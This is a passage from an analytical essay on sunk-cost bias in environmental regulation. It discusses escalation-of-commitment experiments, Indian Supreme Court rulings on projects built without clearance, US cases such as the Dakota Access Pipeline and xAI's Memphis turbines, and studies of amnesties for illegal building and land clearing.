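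Staw's experiment suggests bringing in a new decision-maker as a remedy, because someone who did not make the first choice has no mistake of their own to defend. The two replications gave different results on whether this makes a difference. Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested a change of responsibility in 2022, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the first decision and the later ones to different people.

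Sunk costs can sway people even when someone else bore them. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students still recommended finishing it, while only 2 of 37 recommended starting one. In the experiments on effort, people also persisted more when a partner had done the work. A council officer who did not help build the kitchen may still be reluctant to see it wasted.

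In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw reported that **limits set in advance** and **judging people on their process** both reduced commitment to a losing course. A limit might be a minimum sales figure below which the company will change course. Under the second technique, called process accountability, a superior evaluates how carefully someone made the decision rather than how the investment turned out. A manager who expects this has less need to rescue a failing project to look competent.

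In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the result on process accountability with materials as close as possible to the originals, and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as failed. The replication tested accountability, so it does not settle whether limits work. Limits also need someone to enforce them, because a manager who can set a limit can usually raise it.

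A study of banks suggests that new decision-makers can make a difference when real money is at stake. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers was associated with earlier recognition of bad loans. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody assigned the new managers at random. A bank in trouble may dismiss its managers and write off its loans for the same reason, such as pressure from regulators or a collapse in the local property market. New managers also have a motive to declare losses early, because they can still blame their predecessors and their own later results will look better. Recognising a loss sooner is not always more accurate, since some struggling borrowers recover.

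### From students to regulators

None of these experiments used judges, planning officers or safety reviewers, and many used students. Professionals can show the effect too. In one study that Roth and colleagues reviewed, bank employees did so when choosing between holidays, though another study found no effect among people familiar with the kind of decision they faced. Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) that the politicians escalated their commitment more than other citizens did when they faced sunk costs.

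Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that past mistakes affected later escalation. The effect depended on whether a manager had persisted with a failing project or abandoned a promising one too early. A regulator's staff may likewise remember a harmful product they allowed or a useful one they blocked.

The experiments on students are a better guide to the direction of a reviewer's bias than to its size. A student filling in a questionnaire has no legal standard to apply and no colleague checking the reasoning, but also faces no company threatening to sue and no workers who will lose their jobs. These differences could make a real reviewer's bias weaker or stronger. A reviewer also judges someone else's investment, so the recommendation to finish another company's plane is a closer parallel than Staw's experiment.

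Builders can plan to take advantage of the reluctance to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start more plants before opponents noticed, so that there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" by the time they challenged the licence. As with the factory by the river, this tactic could work even on a reviewer who ignores sunk costs.

Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* reports the experiment closest to withdrawing a product. Groups played the managers of a company that was selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups in the standard version would take it off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. In a separate questionnaire, 97% of respondents called that decision irresponsible. The managers stood to lose future sales as well as past investment, so the experiment does not isolate sunk costs, which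 may have had little to do with their choice. The result is more relevant to a company reviewing its own product than to an independent regulator, whose income does not depend on keeping the drug on sale.

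## Indian court records of projects built without environmental clearance

In India, the owner of a mine, steel plant or large building project generally needs an environmental clearance before starting work. Many owners have started without one, and the Supreme Court has had to decide what happens to their projects. Its judges make decisions about real projects, unlike the students in the sunk-cost experiments.

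### The rule of 2006 and the gap in it

The Environmental Impact Assessment Notification of 2006, a central government regulation under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, forbids "any construction work, or preparation of land" before clearance, except for securing the site. An application can go through four stages. Screening determines whether a smaller project needs an impact study, and scoping determines what the study must cover. People who would be affected can then object at a public consultation. Finally, a committee weighs the likely effects, the objections and the proposed safeguards. Justice Joymalya Bagchi explained for the Supreme Court in *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2026) that this review comes before the work because the harm can still be prevented at that point.

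Until April 2024, starting a project without environmental clearance was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ₹100,000, or both. Parliament then replaced prosecution with civil penalties. A company now owes between ₹100,000 and ₹1.5 million, plus ₹100,000 for every day the violation continues, and its managers can be imprisoned only if the penalty goes unpaid.

The government has a general power to close a plant, but neither the Act nor the notification specifies whether a project that started before clearance must be demolished or may continue, or on what terms.

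The government gave violators a series of exemptions. Under a 1994 rule, it repeatedly extended the deadline for getting clearance, and a 2002 circular let factories already in production apply late. It issued similar memoranda in 2010, 2012 and 2013. In 2015 the National Green Tribunal, a specialised environmental court, struck down the 2012 and 2013 memoranda and warned that repeated forgiveness would encourage violators "to flout the law repeatedly".

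In March 2017 the government amended the 2006 rule with another notification, rather than a memorandum, which an official can simply sign. It first published a draft and considered objections. Projects already in violation on 14 March 2017 had six months to apply for clearance. When opponents challenged the scheme in the Madras High Court, the government's lawyer promised that it would "clearly and certainly be only a one-time measure". The High Court later allowed another thirty days, until 13 April 2018.

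In July 2021 the environment ministry issued a new memorandum, this time with no cut-off date. It cited an order in which the Tribunal had asked for a proper procedure for handling violations. A project that the rules would never have permitted had to be closed or demolished. Any other project had to stop until experts had appraised it "as if it was a new proposal". Its owner also had to pay to repair the damage, plus a fee of 1% of the project's cost and 0.25% of its turnover during the violation. Owners who reported themselves paid half the fee.

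### Strict words and lenient orders

Between 2017 and 2022, the Supreme Court decided five cases about projects built without environmental clearance. The table is based on the 2026 judgment's account of those cases. Indian courts call retrospective approval "ex post facto clearance". A crore is 10 million rupees.

| Case | What the Court said | What it did with the project |
|---|---|---|
| *Common Cause* (2017), mines operating without clearance or beyond its limits | Retrospective clearance is "completely alien to environmental jurisprudence". | Suspended the mines without clearance, but let them apply for it. They could restart once they had it and had paid the full price of the minerals they had taken illegally. |
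| *Alembic* (2020), pharmaceutical plants | The 2002 circular was only an administrative instruction and could not weaken the rule. | Left the plants' late clearances in place and let them keep running. Each plant paid ₹10 crore. |
| *Electrosteel* (2021), a steel plant built away from its approved site | Clearance is non-negotiable, but the 1986 Act does not prohibit granting it late in exceptional cases. | Let the plant run while the authorities decided its late application. |
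| *Pahwa Plastics* (2022), formaldehyde plants with about 8,000 workers | The 2017 scheme is valid, and so is the 2021 memorandum. | Overturned the Tribunal's order to close the plants. |
| *D. Swamy* (2022), a plant treating medical waste | The same, and closing a plant that prevents pollution would harm the public. | Let the plant continue. |

The Court did not order demolition in any of the five. It came closest to a refusal with the mines, which had to stop work and give up the value of what they had dug out.

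The owners were not equally to blame, though. In *Pahwa Plastics*, the state pollution board had approved the plants and believed that they needed no environmental clearance. The medical waste plant in *D. Swamy* had opened before the rule covered such plants, so letting it continue was more like grandfathering than forgiveness. The pharmaceutical companies had obtained their late clearances under a government circular. The mine owners had the weakest excuse and were treated most harshly, so the Court's leniency depended at least partly on how much the owners were at fault.

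The judges' reasons mostly concern the future. In *Electrosteel* they considered the workers who would lose their jobs and the plant's contribution to the economy. A reviewer who ignores sunk costs would also consider both, so the order is not evidence of the sunk-cost error. In several cases the Court also relied on Article 142 of the Constitution, which lets it make any order necessary for "complete justice" in a particular dispute. It could therefore state a strict rule and spare the project before it without formally changing the rule for later cases.

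Lower courts and later Supreme Court benches then had to decide whether to follow what the Court had said or what it had ordered. In 2025, two Supreme Court benches reached opposite conclusions.

### Three Vanashakti judgments in fourteen months

Vanashakti, an environmental group, asked the Court to strike down the 2021 memorandum, and other petitioners challenged the 2017 scheme. In January 2024 the Court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case.

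On 16 May 2025, Justices Abhay Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan struck down both schemes. They held that even a one-time exemption was illegal because it added to pollution and infringed the right to life, which Indian courts read as including a right to a clean environment. They had little sympathy for the violators, which were companies, property developers, mining businesses and state-owned firms that had knowingly broken the law. They wrote that an owner who started without clearance had to stop and demolish the project even after paying the penalty, and they barred the government from issuing any similar scheme. But they left in place every clearance already granted.

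An association of property developers asked the Court to review the decision. Oka had retired by then, so Bhuyan sat with two judges new to the case, Chief Justice B. R. Gavai and Justice K. Vinod Chandran. On 18 November 2025, they outvoted him and recalled the judgment.

Gavai gave four reasons. First, the May judgment had quoted the strict passages in the earlier cases but missed those in which the Court spared the projects. Second, it had overlooked *Pahwa Plastics* and *D. Swamy*, which a two-judge bench had to either follow or refer to a larger bench. Third, it had wrongly treated a section of the Act about penalties as a ban on keeping the project. Fourth, it would have drastic consequences, because government projects worth nearly ₹20,000 crore (a little over $2 billion) faced demolition. These were 24 central projects worth about ₹8,293 crore and 29 state projects worth about ₹11,168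 crore. They included a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and plants for treating industrial waste water. Gavai argued that demolishing such projects and rebuilding them with a fresh clearance would cause more pollution than it prevented.

Gavai was right to count the ₹20,000 crore to the extent that the government would have to rebuild the same projects. The money spent on a project that nobody would rebuild is a sunk cost. Gavai also relied on a case about Khajuria Lake in Mumbai, which had been filled in and turned into a public park. The Court had refused to restore the lake, partly because doing so would mean felling mature trees, a harm that removing the park would itself cause. It also said restoration would squander the public money spent on the park. This second reason sounds like the sunk-cost error, although destroying the park would also deprive people of its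 future use.

Bhuyan dissented. He argued that the Court had spared projects under Article 142 because of their particular facts, and that those orders set no precedent. In his view, the benches in *Electrosteel*, *Pahwa Plastics* and *D. Swamy* had themselves ignored binding decisions. He also objected to replacing precaution with payment, because polluters pay only after the damage is done. *Our environmental futures* (The Leaflet, 2026) quotes him calling the recall "a step in retrogression".

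The May judgment had protected clearances already granted but not applications still awaiting a decision. Bhuyan thought the Court could help owners who were still waiting and faced demolition by modifying the paragraph on this protection and keeping the rest of the judgment. If he was right, the value of their projects was a reason to widen the protection, but had no bearing on whether the schemes were lawful.

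Chandran had agreed to the recall without deciding whether the schemes were lawful, so a new bench considered that question afresh. Bagchi, sitting with Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Vipul Pancholi, wrote its judgment of 29 July 2026.

The bench filled the gap in the law by holding that prior clearance is mandatory and that a violation leads "by necessary implication" to closure, demolition and repair of the damage at the owner's expense. Paying a penalty does not entitle the owner to keep the project. The bench also held that the government may make exceptions by amending its own rule. The violators an exception helps must differ from other violators in some way connected with protecting the environment, and the exception must go no further than a public interest justifies.

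The bench upheld the 2017 scheme as a narrow amnesty, open for a limited time and only to projects in violation on a fixed date. Central authorities had to appraise every application, an accredited or government laboratory had to assess the damage, and compensation had no upper limit.

The court struck down the 2021 memorandum for two reasons. An administrative instruction cannot change a regulation, and the memorandum, which had no closing date and no defined class of projects, gave owners a permanent alternative to getting clearance before they built. The court overruled *Pahwa Plastics* and *D. Swamy* to the extent that they had treated the memorandum as valid, and it rejected the statement in *Electrosteel* that the law allowed late clearances.

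However, the ruling on the memorandum applied only to the future. Clearances already granted under either scheme remain valid unless someone challenges them individually. Pending applications can proceed, and the authorities may reconsider applications they rejected solely because of the 2024 suspension or the May 2025 judgment, but they may not accept new ones. The bench explained that the Court's own changing orders had left owners uncertain, and that hospitals, slum rehabilitation and irrigation for drought-prone areas were at stake.

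The most severe of the three judgments and the most recent both left existing clearances in place. The benches disagreed mainly about projects still waiting for clearance and about what the government could offer in future. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* points out that the final outcome was close to what Bhuyan proposed in his dissent.

### A single amnesty or a permanent route

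The bench's distinction between the two schemes depends on whether a single, time-limited amnesty really differs from a permanent route.

An amnesty can bring hidden violators under regulation. Owners of unapproved factories have good reason to avoid inspectors if they expect demolition. An amnesty lets them apply for clearance, but they must let experts measure the damage and then pay to repair it. The stated purpose of the 2017 scheme was to regulate such violators, on the grounds that leaving them "unregulated and unchecked" would damage the environment more.

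Demolition can also cause further damage or hurt people who broke no rule. In *Goel Ganga*, a developer had built more than its clearance allowed, and many buyers had moved in. The Court left the building standing but ordered the developer to pay ₹100 crore or 10% of the project's cost, whichever was higher, and banned further construction. In Delhi, officials cut down trees for hospital approach roads in defiance of a court order. The roads were finished by the time the Court ruled, so it ordered new planting over 185 acres.

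None of these arguments depends on when the owner started building. Demolishing a block of flats begun in 2019 would hurt its residents as much as demolishing one begun in 2016. If the arguments are sound, they support leniency towards both, which is roughly what the permanent route offered.

Some of the bench's criticisms of the 2021 memorandum also apply to the 2017 scheme, which it upheld. The bench objected that experts judging a finished project cannot compare alternative sites, and that a public hearing comes too late to influence the design. The 2017 scheme also dealt with projects that had already started, and any that were finished could not move to a better site either.

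The bench also faulted the memorandum for admitting any project of a permissible type, whether or not the public had a special interest in keeping it. The 2017 scheme, as the judgment describes it, had no such test either and based eligibility on the date of the violation. A future amnesty that followed the bench's reasoning would therefore have to be narrower than the 2017 scheme, which the bench approved.

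The main remaining reason to distinguish the schemes is their effect on future builders. A company deciding whether to wait for clearance could not use the amnesty after it closed in 2018, but it could have planned around the 2021 memorandum. Suppose a factory cost ₹100 crore to build and ran for two years without clearance, with a turnover of ₹40 crore a year. The fee would be ₹1 crore for the building plus ₹0.2 crore for the turnover, or 1.2% of the building cost. The bench called compensation on this scale a "flea-bite". An owner who reported the violation would pay half the fee.

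Besides paying the fee, the owner had to repair the damage and stop operating until clearance came. Under the law in force since April 2024, the daily penalty for those two years would add ₹7.3 crore, about six times the fee, if officials imposed it in full. How much an owner gained under the memorandum by starting early therefore depends a good deal on enforcement, which the bench described as lax.

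A closing date deters future builders only if they believe the government will not offer another, and in India they have little reason to believe that. The 2017 scheme was at least the fifth measure of its kind since 2002, and the 2021 memorandum followed despite the promise in the Madras High Court. The Court held in *Pahwa Plastics* that the promise did not bind the government, because a lawyer's statement cannot remove the power to amend a regulation. The 2026 bench accepted this.

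The memorandum was also open to projects that started after the 2017 cut-off. Suppose a developer began work in 2019, when the government had promised no further amnesty, and applied in 2022. Under the July 2026 judgment, the developer keeps any clearance already granted, and an application still pending goes ahead. Someone who ignored the deadline could therefore get much the same opportunity as someone who met it. Supreme Court Observer criticises the bench for faulting the memorandum because it treated violators almost the same as owners who obeyed the law, then doing something similar for everyone who had already applied.

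This generosity was understandable, because owners who applied under an official procedure had some grounds for relying on it, especially after the Court declared it valid in 2022. But each time the Court protects people who relied on an exemption, it becomes safer to rely on the next one. The Madras High Court made a similar point in 2024, when it struck down the memorandum and called the series of exemptions a "new normal", though it too protected the applications already filed.

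The 2026 judgment makes another amnesty harder to issue. The government can no longer issue one by memorandum. It has to publish a draft, consider objections and put the final notification before Parliament, and opponents can then argue in court that the notification fails the two tests. But the judgment does not limit how many amnesties the government may offer, and the Court kept its own power to grant late clearances under Article 142.

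Publishing a draft scheme can give developers an incentive to build before getting clearance. The government published the draft of the 2017 scheme on 10 May 2016, ten months before the final version. The final version covered any project in violation on the day it was issued, so a project that started illegally during those ten months could qualify. A future scheme could avoid this by excluding projects that start after the draft is published.

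Many of the projects Gavai listed were public, and fining a public hospital mostly moves money from one public budget to another. Since 2024, the head of a government department that starts work without clearance can be penalised a month's basic salary, unless the head did not know or took proper care. The 2026 bench said that future schemes should go further by making officials responsible for unjustified violations personally liable and subject to disciplinary action.

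Judges warned that forgiving violations encourages more of them. The history of exemptions is consistent with that warning, but it would look the same if officials had never enforced the rule. Telling these explanations apart would require data on what builders did before and after an amnesty.

### What litigated cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often Indian authorities refuse projects that already exist. A dispute reaches the Supreme Court only if somebody objects to a project and somebody then appeals. In *Alembic* and *Pahwa Plastics*, the Tribunal had ordered closure and the Supreme Court reversed it. The cases leave out owners who accepted such an order or could not afford to appeal, which makes the authorities look more lenient than they are. They also leave out projects that nobody challenged, which makes the authorities look stricter than they are.

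The 2026 bench also chose which precedents to discuss, and in most of them the Court had spared a project. Courts do sometimes refuse, as the Bombay High Court did in March 2025 when it upheld the closure of a mall. The owner's appeal reached the Supreme Court along with the Vanashakti petitions, but the bench sent it to other judges because it raised separate issues.

Published reasons are also limited evidence of why judges decided as they did. A judge influenced by the money already spent could write the same opinion about jobs and pollution as a judge who decided on those grounds. In 2026 the bench rejected the sunk-cost argument as a matter of law, stating that an owner's financial loss is no reason to relax the rule, but this doesn't show how the cost of a finished building affected earlier decisions.

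The 2026 judgment does not give the rate at which the expert committees refused late applications, or the rate at which they refused similar projects whose owners had applied on time. A researcher would need both figures to measure the effect of building first.

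## United States records of projects that ran before their review was finished

India's rule forbids work on a project until the government gives permission. The main American law on environmental review, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), is weaker. It requires a federal agency to write a full study, called an environmental impact statement, before approving a project that may significantly affect the environment. Once the agency has considered the effects, it can approve the project however harmful they are. The study therefore protects the environment mainly by influencing officials, so it matters whether they read it before or after the project has started.

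### Breyer's account of commitment

Stephen Breyer explained why timing matters in two opinions he wrote as an appeals judge, before he joined the Supreme Court. The first, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Watt* (Breyer, 1983), concerned a plan by the Department of the Interior to auction rights to drill for oil near Georges Bank, a fishing area off New England. The department's study assumed the tracts held about 1.73 billion barrels. The department later cut the estimate by 97% but did not revise the study. Less oil meant less drilling, but the department's own papers suggested that many of the harms would shrink much less than the benefits.

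A trial judge halted the auction the day before it was due. The government appealed, arguing that the auction itself would do no harm, because the oil companies would need further permission to drill and a court could cancel the leases later. Breyer answered that by then the companies would have put time and effort into planning, and state and federal agencies would have made their own plans around the leases. The government might decide again after a new study, but it would be less likely to change its decision, because it is "far easier to influence an initial choice" than to reverse it.

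*Sierra Club v. Marsh* (Breyer, 1989) applied the same argument to construction. Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on an uninhabited island and connect it to the mainland with a causeway. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the study exaggerated the need for the terminal and neglected less harmful options, such as a two-berth terminal. A trial judge refused to stop the work while he considered the case, partly because Maine could remove the causeway later.

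Breyer thought this overlooked the people who would come to depend on the causeway. Workers, businesses and officials would grow attached to the project, and newcomers to the island might lobby to keep it. He also suggested that people may have a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". Only this instinct resembles the sunk-cost error. Breyer based his account on judges' experience of how agencies behave, and gave no data on how often such commitment changes a decision.

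Winning the case later might not help the Sierra Club, because under NEPA a judge can order a new study but cannot make the agency choose differently. Breyer contrasted this with a law protecting land that Alaskans use for hunting and fishing, which limits what an agency may decide, not only what it must study. A judge could enforce those limits after work had begun, so stopping the work early was less important.

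This reasoning supports an early injunction, a court order that stops work while the dispute continues. In the factory example, an injunction would let officials read the study before construction raised the threshold for refusal. But an injunction delays projects that turn out to be acceptable, and Breyer required judges to weigh that delay. He told the trial judge to reconsider the Maine case but did not himself order the work to stop.

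### How the Supreme Court narrowed the remedy

The Supreme Court has since made such injunctions harder to get. In *Winter* (2008), a case about the Navy's use of sonar near whales, it held that a challenger must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. In *Monsanto* (2010), a trial judge had banned most planting of a genetically engineered alfalfa until the government completed a missing study. The Court overturned the ban and held that a breach of NEPA creates no presumption in favour of an injunction. The challenger must show irreparable injury that money could not compensate for, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest support stopping the project.

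These decisions did not reject Breyer's account of commitment, and he had applied a similar test himself. But they make it difficult to stop a project whose main danger is an unlikely but potentially catastrophic accident.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) limited the use of the other remedy, which is to cancel the approval. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court cancelled key parts of the approval because the board's study, more than 3,600 pages long, did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer substantially to an agency's decisions about what to study. He added that a flawed study does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason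 to believe the agency might reject the project after correcting the flaw.

If a better study would lead to the same approval, cancelling the first approval causes delay for little benefit. But if Breyer was right, construction makes the agency less likely to reject a project. A judge who asks whether the agency might change its mind could then get a different answer after construction than before, even though the flaw in the study is the same. The Court did not have to face this problem because nobody had built the railway yet.

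### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois, mostly across private land. The Army Corps of Engineers had authority over only 37 miles of it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Dakota Access Pipeline (DAPL)*. The developer could therefore build most of the pipeline before the Corps decided whether it could cross under Lake Oahe.

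In July 2016 the Corps concluded from a short assessment that the crossing would have no significant impact and so did not need a full study. After large protests, it withheld the easement (the right to cross federal land), and in January 2017 it announced a full study. Days later President Trump took office and told the Corps to speed up the approval. The Corps cancelled the study on 7 February and granted the easement the next day, and oil was flowing by June.

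| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | A federal judge finds gaps in the assessment. He later leaves the easement in force while the Corps fills them. |
| August 2018 | The Corps reaches the same conclusion as before. |
| March 2020 | The judge orders a full study. |
| July 2020 | He cancels the easement and orders the company to empty the pipeline within 30 days. |
| August 2020 | An appeals court suspends the shutdown. |
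| January 2021 | The appeals court upholds the cancellation but reverses the shutdown. |
| May 2021 | The Corps lets the oil keep flowing, and the judge refuses an injunction. |
| March 2025 | The judge dismisses a new lawsuit as premature. |
| December 2025 | The Corps publishes the final study. |
| May 2026 | The Corps grants a new easement with added conditions. |

Judge James Boasberg ordered the full study because the Corps had not resolved experts' criticisms of the company's leak detection, the operator's safety record, the plans for a winter spill and the estimate of the worst possible spill. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), he described a concern that the detection system might miss leaks smaller than 1% of the flow, which could let as much as 6,000 barrels a day escape without setting off an alarm.

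The appeals court overturned the shutdown order because cancelling an easement, unlike cancelling a construction permit, does not by itself require the activity to stop. Without an easement, the pipeline was trespassing on federal land, and the Corps, which managed the land, could decide what to do about it. The Corps's general policy was to remove such intrusions, but it told the court that it had no duty to act by any particular date. Boasberg (2021), in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, complained that the pipeline had kept operating as if the courts had never cancelled the easement, and blamed the Corps for refusing to take a position under two presidents.

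The tribes then asked Boasberg for an injunction to stop the oil while the Corps carried out the study. He refused because they had not shown that irreparable harm was likely, although a small chance of a very damaging spill had been enough to require the study.

In 2024 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued again, arguing that the Corps could not let the pipeline run without an easement. Boasberg ruled that the tribe had to wait for the study. According to Steurer, the judge wrote that the tribe was "not yet entitled to a second bite at the apple", however frustrating the delay.

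When Boasberg ordered the shutdown in 2020, the Corps expected the study to take about thirteen months. He warned that if the oil kept flowing, neither the Corps nor the company would have much incentive to finish on time. The final study came out almost five and a half years after his order. The delay fits his warning but does not prove it, because the average federal study took 3.6 years anyway. The presidency also changed hands twice, and the tribe stopped helping to prepare the study in 2022, citing a lack of transparency.

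DRG News (2026) lists the five options that the final study compared: removing the pipeline, draining it and leaving it in the ground, granting an easement on the old terms, granting one on new terms, or rerouting the pipeline. The Corps chose to grant an easement on new terms, which require the company to improve leak detection, monitor groundwater and surface water, and let independent experts review its safety systems. According to Steurer, the company also has to arrange another water supply and a plan for distributing food in case of a spill.

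The study therefore led to safeguards that address some of the criticisms from 2020. In principle, it could also have led the Corps to remove or reroute the pipeline, but by then rerouting would have required new permits and construction. In 2015, before building either crossing, the company had replaced a planned one north of Bismarck with the one at Lake Oahe.

The final decision doesn't show that the completed pipeline biased the Corps. Water intakes downstream of the Bismarck route served about 84,500 people, compared with about 8,000 downstream of the Lake Oahe crossing, so the Corps might also have chosen Lake Oahe after an unbiased study in 2016. Political support also mattered. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, a former governor of North Dakota, announced the approval at an oil industry conference.

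Use of the pipeline grew during the review. In 2020 Dakota Access put the pipeline's capacity at 570,000 barrels a day. *US Finalizes Easement for Dakota Access Crude Oil Pipeline* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that it was carrying up to 750,000. By the time of the decision it moved almost half of North Dakota's oil. *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota* (Mindock, 2026) reports that the new easement lasts 25 years and that the latest approvals allow 1.1 million barrels a day. A shutdown would therefore disrupt more people's business than one in 2017 would have.

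Energy Transfer, the developer, says the pipeline has always complied with regulations and runs at least 95 feet below the riverbed. In court, Dakota Access argued that a shutdown would move oil onto trains, which it considered more dangerous. Its lawyers also pointed to losses for the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, a tribe in the oil-producing region, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Dakota Access line can stay open pending review* (2021).

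Standing Rock says that the pipeline threatens its only source of drinking water and violates its treaty rights and sovereignty. In its October 2026 lawsuit, the tribe argues that the Corps underestimated the chance of a rupture and overestimated how well the company could contain one. This case may be harder to win than the one in 2020, when the tribe only had to show that a required study was missing. Now there is a 464-page study, and under *Seven County* judges should defer to the agency that wrote it.

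### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

Air pollution law can be stricter than NEPA, because an air permit limits what a plant may emit. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so that summer xAI began running gas turbines on the site without an air permit.

The dispute was about whether the turbines needed a permit. The Shelby County Health Department said it had no authority over turbines that stayed in one place for less than 364 days. Federal rules exempt some portable "nonroad" engines that stay in one place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, argued that the exemption did not cover large turbines supplying a data centre, and that xAI should have obtained a permit before installing them.

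In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That April the law centre published aerial photographs showing 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images the law centre released soon afterwards showed heat coming from 33. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. On 2 July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027.

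The law centre estimated that all 35 turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The permit limited the 15 turbines to 87 tons, or about 6 tons per turbine, compared with at least 34 tons per turbine in the estimate. The turbines may have emitted less than the estimate, but the gap suggests that pollution controls and an enforceable limit can matter even when they come late.

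Two sets of measurements of the surrounding air do not establish how much the turbines harmed residents' health. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they lasted only two days and did not measure ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site was 79% higher than before the data centre opened, though the average had changed little.

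By the time the county issued the permit, xAI had used Colossus to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. Refusing the permit could have stopped future emissions, but xAI would still have gained the time. Unlike an oil pipeline, turbines on trailers are easy to remove, so the county could allow some of them without keeping all 35.

xAI used temporary turbines again for a second data centre, this time across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators also treated them as exempt. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on turbine emissions that went against this reading of the exemption. The NAACP gave notice of another lawsuit in February, and in March Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines for the site.

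### How weighing disruption rewards speed

When federal judges in Washington find that an agency has acted unlawfully, they normally cancel its decision, but they can leave it in force while the agency corrects the error. Under a 1993 case, *Allied-Signal*, they should consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause, given that the agency might reach the same decision again.

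In the pipeline case, Boasberg found the first part easy because the Corps had failed to produce a study the law required. The second part was much closer. Dakota Access said a shutdown could cost it $643 million in the second half of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021, and predicted that oil producers would have to close thousands of wells. Several states warned that grain farmers would pay more for rail cars if they had to compete with oil companies for them. The tribes called these forecasts exaggerated, noting that the pandemic had already closed as many as 7,000 wells.

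There was some reason to doubt the forecasts. In 2016 the company warned that it could lose contracts if oil was not flowing by January 2017, but the oil started in June and no contracts ended. Still, most of the disruption from a shutdown, whatever its true size, existed only because the pipeline was in use. In 2017 one witness who opposed a shutdown told the court that the impact would not have been severe if the pipeline had not begun operating that June.

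Boasberg recognised that if losses like these could save an unlawful permit, companies and agencies would spend as much as possible as early as possible and then complain of disruption. He wrote that under NEPA "it is better to ask for permission than forgiveness". He therefore gave less weight to the company's losses, because it had started pumping oil while the tribes were challenging its easement in court.

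This approach works less well when cancelling a permit would hurt people who took no such risk. Boasberg discussed a Virginia power line that the Corps had also approved without the required study. The judge in that case left the permit in force because cancelling it could have made the electricity supply unreliable for hundreds of thousands of people. It would also have meant dismantling 17 towers that the Corps might later allow the company to rebuild. Boasberg treated the pipeline differently because the losses fell mainly on Dakota Access and the oil industry. A company that expects a legal challenge therefore has a reason to connect customers quickly, because a judge may count their losses even while discounting the company's own.

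Still, a judge who ignored disruption would sometimes do more harm than good. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, cancelled the federal approval of a gas export terminal already under construction in Texas because of flaws in the environmental review. In March 2025 the same judges revised their opinion and left the approval in force while the agency redid the work (*City of Port Isabel v. FERC*, 2025).

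If judges ruled earlier, less would depend on the project and the conflict would be smaller. Standing Rock first sued in July 2016, before the company had finished the pipeline. But its first requests for an injunction relied on other laws and failed, and Boasberg did not order the full study until oil had been flowing for almost three years.

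## Statistical studies of amnesties for illegal building and land clearing

To test the Indian judges' warning that forgiveness encourages violations, researchers have to estimate what people would have done if the government had forgiven nobody. Economists have made such an estimate for forest clearing in Brazil. Turkey and Italy have each received millions of applications for building amnesties, but there is much less evidence of their effects.

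### Brazil's Forest Code of 2012

Brazil's Forest Code requires owners of rural land to keep part of it, called the legal reserve, under native vegetation. In the Amazon rainforest, the legal reserve is normally 80% of the property. Many owners cleared more than the law allowed, and Brazil revised the code in 2012 partly for their benefit.

Under the terms Wallmann (2020) describes in *A Fresh Start?*, an owner who had cleared too much forest before 22 July 2008 could escape fines and prosecution by entering the property in a new national land registry and agreeing to a plan to restore some of it. The plan could require less replanting than the ordinary rules, and small landholders did not have to restore their legal reserve at all. By one estimate, the revised code freed over 30 million hectares for farming, an area about the size of Italy.

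Nobody could qualify by clearing land while Congress debated the revision, because the cut-off date had already passed. India's 2017 scheme, by contrast, covered projects that started after the government published its draft. Satellite images also make it hard to pass off a new clearing as an old one. But an owner could still clear forest hoping that a later amnesty would have a later cut-off date.

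Sant'Anna and Costa (2021), in *Environmental regulation and bail outs under weak state capacity*, looked for this behaviour among owners who had obeyed the old law. The amnesty gave these owners no direct benefit, so it would have affected them mainly by showing that the government forgives people who break the law. The owners it forgave are harder to study because the amnesty also removed their fines, raised the value of their land and required a restoration plan, any of which could have changed their behaviour. They also had less forest left to clear.

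The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change. Here the law-abiding owners are the treated group and the forgiven owners are the comparison group. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of land each group clears in a year.

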